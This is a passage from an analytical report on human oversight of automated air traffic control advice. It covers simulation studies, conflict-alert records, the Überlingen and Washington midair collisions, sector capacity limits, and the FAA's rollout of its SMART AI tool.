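Rerouting aircraft around storms remained largely manual, and controllers did it less well when they had several demands at once. Prevot and colleagues compared the minutes that aircraft spent inside storm cells with the minutes expected if nobody had rerouted them. When storms were growing and arrivals were light, aircraft still spent 29% of the expected minutes inside storms. With heavy arrivals, they spent 49%. The forecast assumed that storms would keep their size, so a route that looked clear could lead into a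 storm a few minutes later. This made rerouting harder in both cases, but the heavier demands probably left controllers less time to correct a route once the storm had grown.

The researchers also asked controllers which tasks they would like to take back or give away. On 17 occasions, controllers named something they wanted to do themselves. On 13 of these they wanted to approve climbs and descents, which the software predicted worst and which accounted for most of the losses of separation. On eight they wanted to solve short-term conflicts by hand. They did not ask to approve everything, and having to approve everything would have brought back the problem of 2007.

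### Four stages of automation

Another Ames simulation compared four stages, from roughly current practice to nearly full automation. In an early stage, controllers had better conflict warnings and a tool for testing routes, but still issued every route change by voice. In a later one, the software suggested quick heading changes that took effect only if the controller acted on them. In the last stage, the software detected conflicts, sent its own early and late resolutions, and alerted the controller to exceptional cases.

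Overall performance was best in the last stage. Controllers handled twice the normal peak traffic and rated the arrangement as highly acceptable, but aircraft still lost separation in some sectors. The reasons are most likely the same as in the three-hour runs, because the last stage also relied on software to detect and resolve conflicts, and a person's approval would not have corrected a missed detection.

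The comparison favours more automation at high traffic levels, but it does not isolate the effect of removing the controller's approval, because every aircraft in the last stage was also assumed to have data link. Data link by itself frees the voice channel, which would help controllers under any mode. To isolate the effect of approval, researchers would have to keep the data link, display and detection software the same and change only whether resolutions need the controller's approval.

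### Time saved and awareness lost

Critics of management by exception say that it saves controllers time but reduces their awareness, so they are least able to help when they are needed. The Ames work is good evidence that it saves time. One person supervised sectors with up to 62 aircraft and had almost nothing to do in quiet periods.

There is much less evidence for the second half. A direct test would give controllers the same conflict with and without software that points it out, and compare how soon they act and which solution they choose. The 2007 runs don't allow this comparison, because software found the conflicts in manual mode too. Homola deliberately excluded awareness, bias and automation failures from the study, and recommended studying missed detections in later work.

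Homola and colleagues report that participants in the 30-minute runs of 2010 thought they had kept reasonable awareness of the traffic. But such self-reports are weak evidence, since people can't report an aircraft they never noticed. The observers' ratings in the FAA's conflict-probe simulation and Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment with inaccurate software suggest that controllers do lose awareness. Both studies concern software that helps with detection, so it is unknown how much more awareness controllers lose when the software also sends the solution.

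Shift changes might expose weak awareness, because the incoming controller has to learn the traffic situation from a short briefing. In the three-hour runs, 13 of the 42 losses (31%) fell in the first ten or last three minutes of a controller's shift. Those minutes make up 22% of an hour, so about nine losses would fall there by chance. The excess is too small to prove anything. Nearly half of the losses came in the third hour, possibly because of fatigue, but with so few cases that pattern is uncertain too.

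The display may have limited controllers' awareness more than their attention did. With the usual labels, 90 aircraft cover the screen in overlapping text. The researchers therefore reduced most aircraft to a small symbol, in 2010 with only the altitude beside it, and drew attention to those that needed action. Controllers could call up the rest of the information for any aircraft, but to find a conflict that the software had missed, they would have had to open many labels to learn where the aircraft were going. Telling controllers to stay alert would not help much with such a display, nor would restoring the full labels, which would be unreadable at that density.

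### How far the results carry over

All the aircraft in the 2007 and 2010 simulations had data link. In 2007, the pilots' stations normally accepted instructions automatically and support staff rarely had to step in, but real crews sometimes refuse instructions. Flight crews in the 2008 simulation judged 95% of the new routes acceptable. Each of the other 5% could have come back to the controller as an exception, with less time left than before.

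During any transition, some aircraft would also lack the equipment. In *Feasibility of Mixed Equipage Operations in the Same Airspace*, Kopardekar, Smith and colleagues increased the number of unequipped aircraft from about 5 to about 20 over a run. The controller has to give each of these aircraft spoken instructions and listen to the readback, and so keeps part of the old workload while supervising the automation.

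Short runs probably made the system look better than it was. In the three-hour runs, the average acceptability rating fell between the first hour and the third, and the share of responses rating the operation uncontrollable rose from about 16% to 25%. Controllers also stayed busy for a while after the storms passed. A 30-minute run would miss most of this, and even three hours with a rotating team is much shorter than months of supervising software that seldom needs help.

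The participants' experience also differed too much between years for a simple comparison. Most of those in 2007 had never been controllers, whereas those in 2010 included active FAA managers certified to work on radar. The managers' skill may have prevented losses that ordinary staff would have allowed. But controllers who had used the tools for years might have done better than people with three days of training.

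The resolution software in these studies followed rules. The trials with learned advice described earlier do not extend the Ames comparison, because none of them increased the traffic while a controller supervised the software. With a learned system, conflicts would increase with traffic in the same way, and crews would need the same time to load a new route. But the system could solve a quite different proportion of conflicts and pass on the others much earlier or later. A system that solved more conflicts but recognised its failures only two minutes before a loss of separation might leave the controller worse off than one that passed on more cases eight minutes before.

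## Alert records and accident investigations

Controllers have used the short-term conflict alert in live traffic for decades, and recordings from their shifts show what they did when it went off. Computer logs show when each alert started and stopped, and radio recordings show when the controller spoke to the aircraft. Neither shows whether the controller had noticed the alert or what he thought of it. Because the alerts do not recommend any action, these records are better evidence of how controllers divide their attention than of how they would judge advice from an AI system.

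### Most alerts need no action

In 2006 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, expressed "serious concern" about how effective alerts to controllers were. The trade magazine AIN (2006) reported in *NTSB: 'Serious Concern' with ATC Alerts* that the board had studied 11 accidents from a little over three years. Senior managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also wanted to know why controllers in several recent incidents seemed not to have responded properly. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) describes the study that followed.

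The researchers collected about a week of alert logs from each of 22 facilities. For each facility they picked the sector and hour with the most alerts, and usually one or two other periods that looked unusual or that local staff considered difficult. They then listened to the radio and telephone recordings from the five minutes before and after each alert. This left 607 conflict alerts for which they could tell whether the controller had responded, 231 from en-route centres and 376 from terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. A response could be an instruction, information about the other aircraft, or a call to another controller, as long as it dealt with the conflict.

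| | En-route centres | Terminal facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts checked against recordings | 231 | 376 |
| Alerts with no response | 62% | 44% |
| Alerts that ended too soon for a response to have had an effect | 31% | 36% |
| Estimated share of alerts that were unnecessary | 87% | 81% |

The figures for short alerts come from a slightly different sample because measuring how long an alert lasted didn't require voice recordings.

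Controllers often had a good reason to say nothing. About half the aircraft in the en-route alerts were military flights, training flights or others whose movements the controller had already arranged. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the selected periods led to an operational error, the FAA's term at the time for a controller letting aircraft get too close.

Of the 394 aircraft that received a response from controllers, 67% received it before the alert went off. The estimates in the last row of the table seem to add these early responses to the alerts that got no response. En route, 62% of alerts got no response, and 67% of the remaining 38% is another 25%, for a total of about 87%.

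That total is probably too high, because an alert that goes off after the controller has given an instruction may still be useful, for example if the pilot has not turned. The calculation also applies a percentage of aircraft to a number of alerts. A later paper, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), gives nuisance rates of 62% and 44%, which are simply the shares without a response.

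Even these lower figures depend on outcomes, because the study counts an alert as a nuisance if the controller overlooked it and the aircraft happened to stay apart. Allendoerfer and colleagues list not seeing or hearing the alert as one possible reason a controller said nothing, but the recordings don't show whether the controller missed the alert or looked and decided that all was well. The absence of operational errors suggests that dangerous oversights were rare, but the sample is too small to show how rare.

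The 16 en-route hours contained 299 conflict alerts, or about 19 an hour, close to the rate in the larger 1992 simulation. The rate varied from 2 an hour at Indianapolis to 35 at Los Angeles. The team looked for the worst hours, so ordinary hours have fewer alerts. If a future tool attached a proposed turn to every alert and the controller reviewed each proposal at the 1992 pace, the reviews would again take nearly a tenth of the controller's time. Most of that time would go to conflicts that the controller had already solved or that would never have happened.

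### Waiting by choice

When an alert came before the controller had acted, the first response was usually slow. In 104 cases the controller first told a pilot about the other aircraft, after a median delay of 78 seconds. In 23 cases the controller first gave an instruction, after a median delay of 88 seconds. If controllers always took that long, a two-minute warning would leave about half a minute for the message and the manoeuvre.

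But most of that time was not review time. Allendoerfer and colleagues separately counted instructions whose wording or context tied them directly to the conflict, such as a turn given "for traffic" or an order to act immediately. In the three cases where such an instruction was the first response after the alert, the median delay was 4 seconds. Three cases are very few, but the delay was similar for warnings that an aircraft was too low. In five cases, controllers passed such a warning on to a colleague, having done nothing earlier, and their median delay was 4.5 seconds.

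The most likely explanation is the researchers' own, that controllers saw most conflict alerts as something to watch and waited to see how the traffic developed. Only about a third of the aircraft that got a response received an instruction, while 91% received information about the other aircraft. Giving information takes little effort, whereas turning an aircraft may create a new conflict and more work. The 88 seconds therefore shouldn't be used in a time budget as the time a controller needs. They do show that a controller may spend the available time waiting for the situation to become clearer, which a designer would miss by allowing time only for reading and deciding.

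### Does a high rate of false alerts do harm?

Allendoerfer and colleagues worried that so many unnecessary alerts would lead controllers to ignore the important ones. They relied on research from other fields, including cars and hospitals, where staff respond to only a small share of alarms. They also cited a finding that people do better without an automated aid when its reliability falls below about 70%. They acknowledged that they had not measured the effect on controllers.

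Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks from live traffic to test whether false alerts make controllers complacent. For each of 497 conflict alerts, they determined whether the alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how long that took, and whether the aircraft lost separation. They classed 47% of the alerts as false. At facilities with more false alerts, they did not find more true alerts without a response, slower responses or more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert, as in the FAA study.

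This is the best evidence on the question from real operations, and it counts against the idea that controllers routinely ignore true alerts because so many are false. It doesn't rule out the effect where it would be most dangerous, when the controller has missed the conflict and the alert is the only warning. Probably few of the roughly 260 true alerts were of that kind, and a controller who has already found the conflict can disregard the alert without harm. Differences in traffic and staff between facilities could also hide a modest effect.

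Radar tracks also can't show what people do to an alarm before it sounds. Allendoerfer and colleagues recall that accident investigators in the 1990s found that someone had muffled a loudspeaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. In one of the researchers' own recordings, a controller told a pilot that incorrect altitude settings in the computer caused the warnings on a particular approach. He had to pass them on anyway, and didn't know whether anyone would ever fix the settings.

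The percentages in these studies are not comparable, because "false" and "unnecessary" mean different things. The FAA calls an alert false if it involves an aircraft that isn't there, perhaps because of a radar error, and a nuisance if it is correct by the software's rules but contains no useful information for the controller. The percentages also depend on local equipment. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in a West African upper-airspace system, of which experts judged 313 to be false. At about one alert a day, those controllers had time to check them, but they had almost no experience of true alerts.

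Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend reducing unnecessary alerts before making any louder. Controllers could already suppress an alert, but this took effort, and they feared blame if the aircraft then lost separation. The researchers suggest a snooze function that would bring a suppressed alert back if, for example, the predicted loss of separation was less than 45 seconds away. They also propose three levels of urgency, so that only the most urgent alerts would flash fast and sound a high-pitched tone. Both ideas would spare controllers some checks without hiding a worsening conflict, although the study didn't test either.

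### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

None of the alerts in the FAA study ended in an accident, so we need accident reports to see how an alert and a controller can both fail. An accident investigation can reconstruct events to the second, but we can't tell from one accident how often such events occur.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo jet near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that part of German airspace. This account follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau. Times are in Coordinated Universal Time, two hours behind local time.

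Two controllers were on duty for the night. At about 21:15 one of them went to rest in a lounge out of calling distance, as was usual when traffic was light. The other then had to work as radar controller, planning controller and supervisor. An assistant stayed to help with routine tasks, but she was not qualified to control traffic.

Technicians were changing the computer systems that night to prepare for new sector boundaries. From 21:13 the controller's display ran in a fallback mode, without the visual conflict alert. The main telephone lines to neighbouring centres went off at 21:23, and the backup telephone system had a fault. A written notice mentioned the fallback mode but didn't explicitly state that the visual alert would be missing, and neither controller knew of the written instructions.

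At 21:26:36 the controller cleared the Boeing to climb to 36,000 feet, as its pilot had asked. The Tupolev's crew called him at 21:30:11, already at the same height. Within a minute, a delayed Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen, a nearby regional airport, appeared on the radar. The controller had to guide it from the next workstation, on a different frequency. He tried to telephone the airport about the Airbus seven times but could not get through.

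| Time | Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | 128 | A conflict alert goes off at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe |
| 21:33:36 | 116 | Karlsruhe makes the first of 11 attempts to call Zurich |
| 21:34:42 | 50 | The airborne collision avoidance systems warn both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
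| 21:34:56 | 36 | The Tupolev's crew start to descend; at the same moment their airborne system calls for a climb, and the Boeing's for a descent |
| 21:34:58 | 34 | The Boeing's pilot switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
| 21:35:00 | 32 | The audible conflict alert goes off in Zurich, but nobody in the room hears it |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, then places the other aircraft to the Tupolev's right, although it is on the left |
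| 21:35:10 | 22 | The Boeing's airborne system calls for a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear them |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | The Tupolev's airborne system calls for a faster climb |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

### How late the instruction was

The BFU concludes that the controller didn't notice the conflict in time, and that his first instruction came too late to keep the required separation. By a rough calculation, it came about 40 seconds too late. At their planned cruising speeds and crossing nearly at right angles, the aircraft closed at about 11 nautical miles a minute. The separation minimum in fallback mode was 7 miles instead of 5, and the aircraft would reach that distance about 38 seconds before the collision. By then the Tupolev had to be 1,000 feet lower. Descending that far at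 1,500 to 2,000 feet a minute takes 30 to 40 seconds, and the message and readback take about 11 seconds, based on the 1992 average. The controller therefore had to start speaking some 80 to 90 seconds before the collision, at about 21:34:03 to 21:34:13, but he started at 21:34:49.

The same calculation shows which warnings could have helped. The missing visual alert would have appeared a little before 21:33, as it was set to appear 120 seconds before the aircraft came within 6.5 miles of each other. The controller would then have had more than a minute to notice it, judge it and start speaking, which was enough time for an 18-second review. The alert in Karlsruhe came later, and if the Zurich controller had answered the first call at once, the two controllers would have had about half a minute to talk before the instruction had to go out.

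The audible alert could not have preserved the separation minimum, even in a silent room, because it was set to sound only once the aircraft were within 6.5 miles of each other, which was far too late. The controller had already been trying to solve the conflict for 11 seconds when it sounded. Technicians later found no fault in the alert, so it had worked as designed.

### Time pressure, staffing and maintenance

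The controller had both aircraft on his frequency, at the same level, for more than four and a half minutes before he acted. Traffic was light, with only three aircraft under his control, and he had plenty of time for the decision itself. But he used up that time dealing with the third aircraft, an Airbus, and a dead telephone before he turned to the conflict, which he may not have known about.

That queue formed mainly because of staffing. Zurich's rules required the planning controller to warn the radar controller if aircraft were no longer sure to be separated where their routes crossed. The paper strips for both flights, probably printed soon after 21:11, showed that both aircraft were to fly at 36,000 feet but didn't mark the crossing point. A second controller at the next workstation could have compared the strips or handled the Airbus. That person might also have missed the conflict,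 but the two tasks would no longer have depended on one man's attention. In its list of causes, the BFU blames the air navigation company's management for failing to staff open workstations at night and for tolerating the practice for years.

Having more people in the room would not have been enough. Five or six technicians were already there, and a manager had stayed near the controller's workstation to coordinate with them. The system manager, whose shift normally ended at about 21:00, was also there. The controller had not been told what either manager was supposed to do, and assumed that he himself had taken over the system manager's duties.

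Maintenance took away the visual alert and the telephone lines, the two things most likely to have interrupted the controller in time. It also added to his workload, because he kept trying to make a call that couldn't go through. The BFU doesn't include the maintenance in its short list of causes, which is defensible because centres have to be able to update their systems. But the maintenance made the poor staffing much more dangerous, and the neighbouring centres didn't know about it. The controller also had to leave one frequency to speak on the other, though accounts differ on how far he had to move. The BFU describes adjacent workstations and says he could roll his chair between them. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a later account, places the two radar displays ten feet apart.

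Time pressure in the narrow sense explains the last 43 seconds better than the four minutes before them. The controller misstated which side of the Tupolev the Boeing was on, and he missed the Boeing's radio call. The main telephone lines were working again by 21:34:37, but nobody had told him, and he left three calls from Karlsruhe unanswered. One would expect such errors from someone who has just discovered an emergency. They made it harder to recover, but the conflict was already critical when he made them.

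### Two instructions at once

The airborne collision avoidance system is the only device in these records that recommended an action. The two crews' responses are a rare real case of people accepting or rejecting automated advice with only seconds to decide. The Boeing's pilot began to follow the system's advice after about two seconds. The Tupolev's crew had already heard the controller's instruction to descend when their system advised a climb. One pilot said so, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the control column. Then the controller repeated his instruction, and the crew descended faster.

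The two crews followed different sources, and the collision would probably have been prevented if both had followed the controller or both had followed their airborne systems. In Eurocontrol's simulations for the investigation, the aircraft passed safely when both crews obeyed their airborne systems. The controller's instruction might have worked too. The Tupolev was 1,110 feet below its original level at the moment of the collision, so the Boeing would have passed overhead if it had stayed at 36,000 feet, although the separation shortly beforehand would have been less than the rules required.

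The airborne systems coordinate with each other so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends, but they had no link to the controller. Equipment to send their instructions to the ground existed but was not yet in use, so he could learn of them only by radio. The Boeing's crew reported their instruction 23 seconds after receiving it. The BFU also found that the rules on the airborne system, from international bodies down to individual airlines, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's crew therefore had only a few seconds to decide something the rules should have made clear years earlier.

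Showing the airborne system's instructions on the controller's display might not have prevented the collision. At that altitude, the system issues its instruction about 35 seconds before the closest approach. A controller who took the 1992 average of 28.6 seconds to read it and pass it on would have finished correcting his own instruction about seven seconds before the collision. He might have been quicker in such a simple case, but a rule that sets in advance whose instruction takes precedence requires no reading time.

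A change to the airborne software, already developed at the time of the accident but introduced later, would have adapted to a crew that didn't comply instead of issuing a more urgent version of the same instruction. Eurocontrol calculated that the modified software would have detected that the first solution was failing and reversed the instructions. The Boeing's crew would then have been told to climb, and the aircraft would have passed at a sufficient distance if the crew had done so.

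Better advice would not remove the risk of such clashes, because each solution can be sound on its own. Clashes also occurred between controllers and software in NASA's three-hour simulations.

### Washington, 29 January 2025

Airspace design played a much larger part in the collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington. The NTSB (2026) told Congress that an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided at about 8:48 in the evening, about half a mile southeast of the airport. The jet was approaching to land, and the helicopter was on a training flight. All 67 people on board both aircraft died.

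The NTSB traced the midair collision over the Potomac River largely to decisions that others had made long before that evening. Its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) names failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management. The NTSB's final report lists the design of the helicopter routes around the airport first among the safety issues. Skores's *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* says the report describes a series of failures in policies and procedures meant to protect the public.

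Route design affects oversight because it limits how much warning anyone can have. If a helicopter route runs close to the path of landing aircraft, normal flights bring the two near each other, and a small error in height or position can turn an acceptable pass into a conflict. This makes it especially hard to choose between early alerts, many of them unnecessary, and late ones. Moving the route avoids that choice and works even when the controller is busy.

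FLYING's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision* (2026) also lists controller workload among the probable causes discussed at the Board's January meeting, along with altimeter errors in Black Hawk helicopters. This supports a link between workload and collision risk but doesn't measure the effect in seconds. A busy controller may notice a conflict late, or notice it in time but have no chance to follow up an instruction. The workload finding also doesn't by itself show that anyone discounted an automated alert. Überlingen is a more useful case for studying how controllers treat alerts under pressure, because its timeline shows which warnings could still have changed the outcome.

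The recommendation at the top of the Board's list is that aircraft carry and use ADS-B In, according to FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*. ADS-B In receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast through ADS-B Out, so pilots can see nearby traffic that is transmitting. They would no longer have to wait for a busy controller to notice a conflict, judge it and find a gap on the radio. But they would still have to look at the display and decide what to do while flying an approach or following a route at night. They would also need to know beforehand whether to act on the display or follow the controller if an instruction comes while they are deciding.

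## Limiting traffic and taking decisions earlier

A controller who has no time to check advice needs fewer tasks or more warning. Redesigning routes, as the Washington investigators recommended, can provide both, but only where a bad route is the cause of the problem. Air traffic organisations also use three methods that are older than AI. They limit how many aircraft enter a sector, divide busy sectors between more people, and settle some problems hours before the aircraft arrive.

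### Thirty-six seconds per aircraft

Every en-route sector in the United States has a Monitor Alert Parameter, the number of aircraft above which FAA software flags the sector as possibly overloaded. Hanson, Gulding and Afshar, in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)*, explain the formula that the FAA used until 2018. It assumed that a controller needs 36 seconds, or 0.6 minutes, for each aircraft:

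limit = average minutes an aircraft spends in the sector ÷ 0.6

A sector's baseline limit was 8 aircraft if they took 5 minutes to cross it, and 17 if they took 10. Longer crossings could not raise the baseline above 18, but a facility could adjust it by three in either direction.

This formula left no time for checking advice. Seventeen aircraft at 36 seconds each required 10.2 minutes of work, and the controller had 10 minutes to do it. Only the ceiling of 18 aircraft created slack, and only in large sectors. Where aircraft stayed 15 minutes, 18 of them required 10.8 minutes of work, or 72% of the controller's time. The 36 seconds may have included a margin, but the figure was the same for every sector, probably because, as Hanson and colleagues point out, the FAA lacked data on how long controllers spend on each aircraft.

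In 1992, controllers took 17.7 seconds to review an advisory, which is a large addition to the 36 seconds. The limit for the 10-minute sector would drop from 17 aircraft to 11 with one advisory per aircraft, or to about 15 with one for every fourth aircraft. The reduction would be smaller if reading the advice saved the controller some problem-solving.

The old limits were also imprecise. Hanson and colleagues analysed 779,095 flights through 42 sectors around Miami in 2015. In one sector, the average crossing time in a single hour differed from the 12-hour average by as much as 49%, enough to move the calculated limit by more than 12 aircraft before the ceiling applied. Leaving out flights that spent less than a minute in a sector raised the calculated limits by one aircraft on average. Errors of this size could easily cancel out a reserve of two aircraft, the amount needed to check advice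 on every fourth flight.

The FAA dropped the formula in November 2018 because the formula ignored differences in workload and complexity between sectors and didn't cover combinations of sectors that one team often works together (FAA, *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters*, 2018). The FAA replaced it with a workload model developed with the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation. The current rule, in the FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, refers to this model but gives no time per aircraft and doesn't require the model to reserve time for checking automated advice.

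The limit on the number of aircraft in a sector only triggers a warning and does not cap traffic. Gilbo, Smith and McKinney explain in *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (2014) that the software predicts the number of aircraft in a sector for each minute and issues alerts for 15-minute periods. Traffic managers normally set it to look 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead. Under the superseded rules in the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014), managers were supposed to act about an hour before the busy period, mainly if the overload would last more than five minutes.

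According to Hanson and colleagues, managers usually accept the extra traffic for a short time, split the sector or assign another controller. In exceptional cases they reduce the traffic by requiring more miles between aircraft on the same route, holding flights at their departure airports, putting aircraft in holding patterns or rerouting them. In contrast, *Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming* (2026) describes a rule that demand must stay below capacity at all times. The American practice is more flexible, but during a few minutes of accepted overload, an advisory can appear and go out of date before anyone reads it.

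### Forty-two minutes per hour

EUROCONTROL limits the share of a controller's working time that tasks may fill. Its method, CAPAN, runs a sector's traffic through a fast-time simulation and adds up the time that the controller's tasks would take. According to Russo's *Determining Sector Capacity*, a sector reaches its theoretical capacity when these tasks fill 70% of working time, or 42 minutes per hour. The other 30% is for work that the model can't count as separate events, such as general monitoring of the radar screen.

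Controllers need those 18 minutes to monitor the screen, which is how they learn where the surrounding aircraft are and what they are doing. They need this knowledge to judge a proposed turn. If they spent the time reading advice instead, they would know less about the traffic they were checking it against.

Planners could instead count each review as a task. Flynn's *ATFM defining managing capacities* outlines a workload model with four kinds of event: entry to the sector, conflict search, conflict resolution and exit. A review could be a fifth, since it has a beginning, an end and a measurable duration. Twenty reviews an hour at the 1992 pace would take 5.9 of the 42 minutes and leave about 36 for everything else. If planners didn't count the reviews, a controller whose sector was at its official capacity would be busy for 80% of the hour instead of 70%. By the simple queueing formula,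 the average time to complete a task would then rise by half.

The 70% figure is a judgement about how hard people should work. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, cites a definition of capacity as the most aircraft a sector can take at an "acceptable level of controller workload", so someone must decide what is acceptable. Other providers may have chosen different percentages. In a question included in ICAO's *Day 3 AirspaceCapacity* (2025), an anonymous delegate claims that Brazil and Saudi Arabia use 60% and the FAA 90%, but these are not official figures.

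Some limits count only how many aircraft enter a sector per hour. *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* points out that such a count treats an aircraft that stays one minute like one that stays 20, and a descending aircraft like one in level flight. Planners compensate with a buffer, so they may reduce a limit of 45 aircraft an hour to 38 because traffic comes in waves, or to 30 if a seasonal airport will add many climbs and descents. They could make a similar deduction for the time spent reviewing advice. If 45 aircraft fill the 42 minutes, each takes 56 seconds. Twenty reviews take 6 of those minutes, and the remaining 36 are enough for about 39 aircraft.

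### Splitting a busy sector

When a sector is about to exceed its limit, managers can divide it between two teams. The gain depends on how they divide it. If aircraft take ten minutes to cross a sector, its limit under the old American formula is 17. If managers split the sector halfway along the route, aircraft spend five minutes in each half, and each half has a limit of 8. The total is 16, slightly lower than before, because every aircraft needs 36 seconds from each of two controllers. If they divide the sector by height and every aircraft stays in one layer throughout, each layer can take 17, for a total of 34.

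The formula exaggerates the difference, since a controller probably spends less time on an aircraft that leaves sooner. It wasn't designed for this purpose, either. Hanson and colleagues found no guidance on setting limits when sectors are split or combined. But the comparison illustrates why splitting helps most when few aircraft cross the new boundary. Climbing and descending aircraft cross a boundary between layers, and they caused most of the losses of separation in NASA's three-hour simulations.

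A split also reduces the number of pairs of aircraft each controller has to compare. Sixteen aircraft make 120 pairs, while two groups of eight make 28 pairs each. The other 64 pairs have one aircraft on each side of the boundary. Most of these will be too far apart to matter, but if two aircraft near the boundary are in conflict, the two controllers have to agree on a solution. They may have to do this by telephone while talking to pilots.

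Smaller sectors also give controllers less room and less warning. At 480 knots, a sector that takes five minutes to cross is 40 nautical miles long. If a tool predicts a conflict eight minutes ahead, the aircraft will be in the next sector when the conflict is due to occur. The first controller can still act, but has to consider traffic that someone else is responsible for. A 30-degree turn moves an aircraft about 4 miles sideways per minute, so an aircraft in the middle of a sector 20 miles wide would reach its edge in two and a half minutes. Splitting a sector can give a controller more time for each aircraft, but it can also make early advice harder to use.

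The most obvious drawback of splitting a sector is the extra staff it requires. If each half has a radar controller and a planning controller, the split takes four people instead of two, and the FAA is already short of controllers. Managers also have to split the sector before the peak, because the new team needs time to learn the traffic from the old one. If they wait until the first controller is overloaded, the handover adds to the overload. Splitting therefore requires a reasonably good forecast and rested controllers who are available at the right time.

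### SMART and the traffic managers

Moving decisions to traffic managers avoids some of these problems, because a flight that has not taken off can wait without anyone watching it. The FAA's SMART tool is the largest current attempt to do more of the work at this stage with AI. It uses about 200 streams of data, including weather, planned flights and the number of controllers on duty, to forecast where demand will exceed capacity. *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* (Davis, 2026) describes it as predictive machine learning, not generative AI. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, the contract also covers a new data platform to replace the FAA's existing traffic flow system, which issues the sector alerts.

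Several people see a recommendation before it affects a flight. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* (Pope, 2026) reports that specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to use them. A proposed reroute then takes effect only if the airline accepts it, according to *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (Hurt, 2026).

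The FAA presents SMART as a way to reduce delays, with less stress for controllers as a further benefit. According to FedScoop, improving safety is not its purpose. *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson) quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy as calling SMART essentially "dumb AI" and reports him saying that controllers remain in charge. The supplier's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, told KUNR that "the machine never makes a decision" and that the traffic manager is the judge. Both men describe accurately who has the authority, but not how carefully the people in the chain check each forecast. With three reviews in a row, a reviewer could easily assume that an earlier one caught any mistake.

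The controllers' union said in September that it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and could not comment on its effects, according to WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). In a letter of 9 October published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to pause the tool. They had seen no safety evaluation, and several sources had told them that front-line staff learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. They also cited research showing that people rely too much on automated recommendations, especially when overworked.

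The most useful questions for oversight in the lawmakers' letter are how much weight staff should give a recommendation, whether they can override it after local managers have accepted it, and whether the FAA records each acceptance and override. The FAA already requires facilities to keep a log of the most serious sector alerts for 45 days, including the analysis, the action taken and the staffing at the time. A similar log for SMART would let investigators compare its forecasts with what happened.

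Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART because they worried it might "hallucinate safety-critical information". "Hallucinate" usually refers to errors by generative AI, which SMART doesn't use, but a predictive model can also make a wrong storm forecast with high confidence. Representative Don Beyer, one of the first critics, said a conversation with the FAA's head had eased some of his worries, according to Graham's *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). He still co-led the October letter and asked for independently verified testing, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*.

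### The first two months

The FAA extended SMART to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October and announced the nationwide expansion on 10 November. The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would precede any nationwide use, but the FAA made the announcement on day 50. According to Davis, officials said they had tested the tool in phases and trained employees before the expansion. Pope notes that the FAA did not answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training in the announcement.

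By then, the FAA credited SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights, Pope reports. These flights were on average 10 minutes shorter and used almost 80 gallons less fuel each. There were fewer than four reroutes a day on average, so the reviewers probably had plenty of time for each. But the recommendations are unevenly spread. Delta Air Lines told Hurt that 29 of its flights accepted reroutes around weather in Atlanta on 4 November alone. Traffic managers are likely to receive the most advice on stormy days, when they are also busiest with other work.

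Delta also said that FAA facilities around Atlanta had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86%. Figures on how people respond to AI advice in live air traffic operations are rare, but this one comes from an airline that supports the project. An overall acceptance rate also doesn't show whether the managers rejected the right recommendations. To find out, the FAA would have to check afterwards whether the forecast congestion appeared and whether the rejected routes would have worked.

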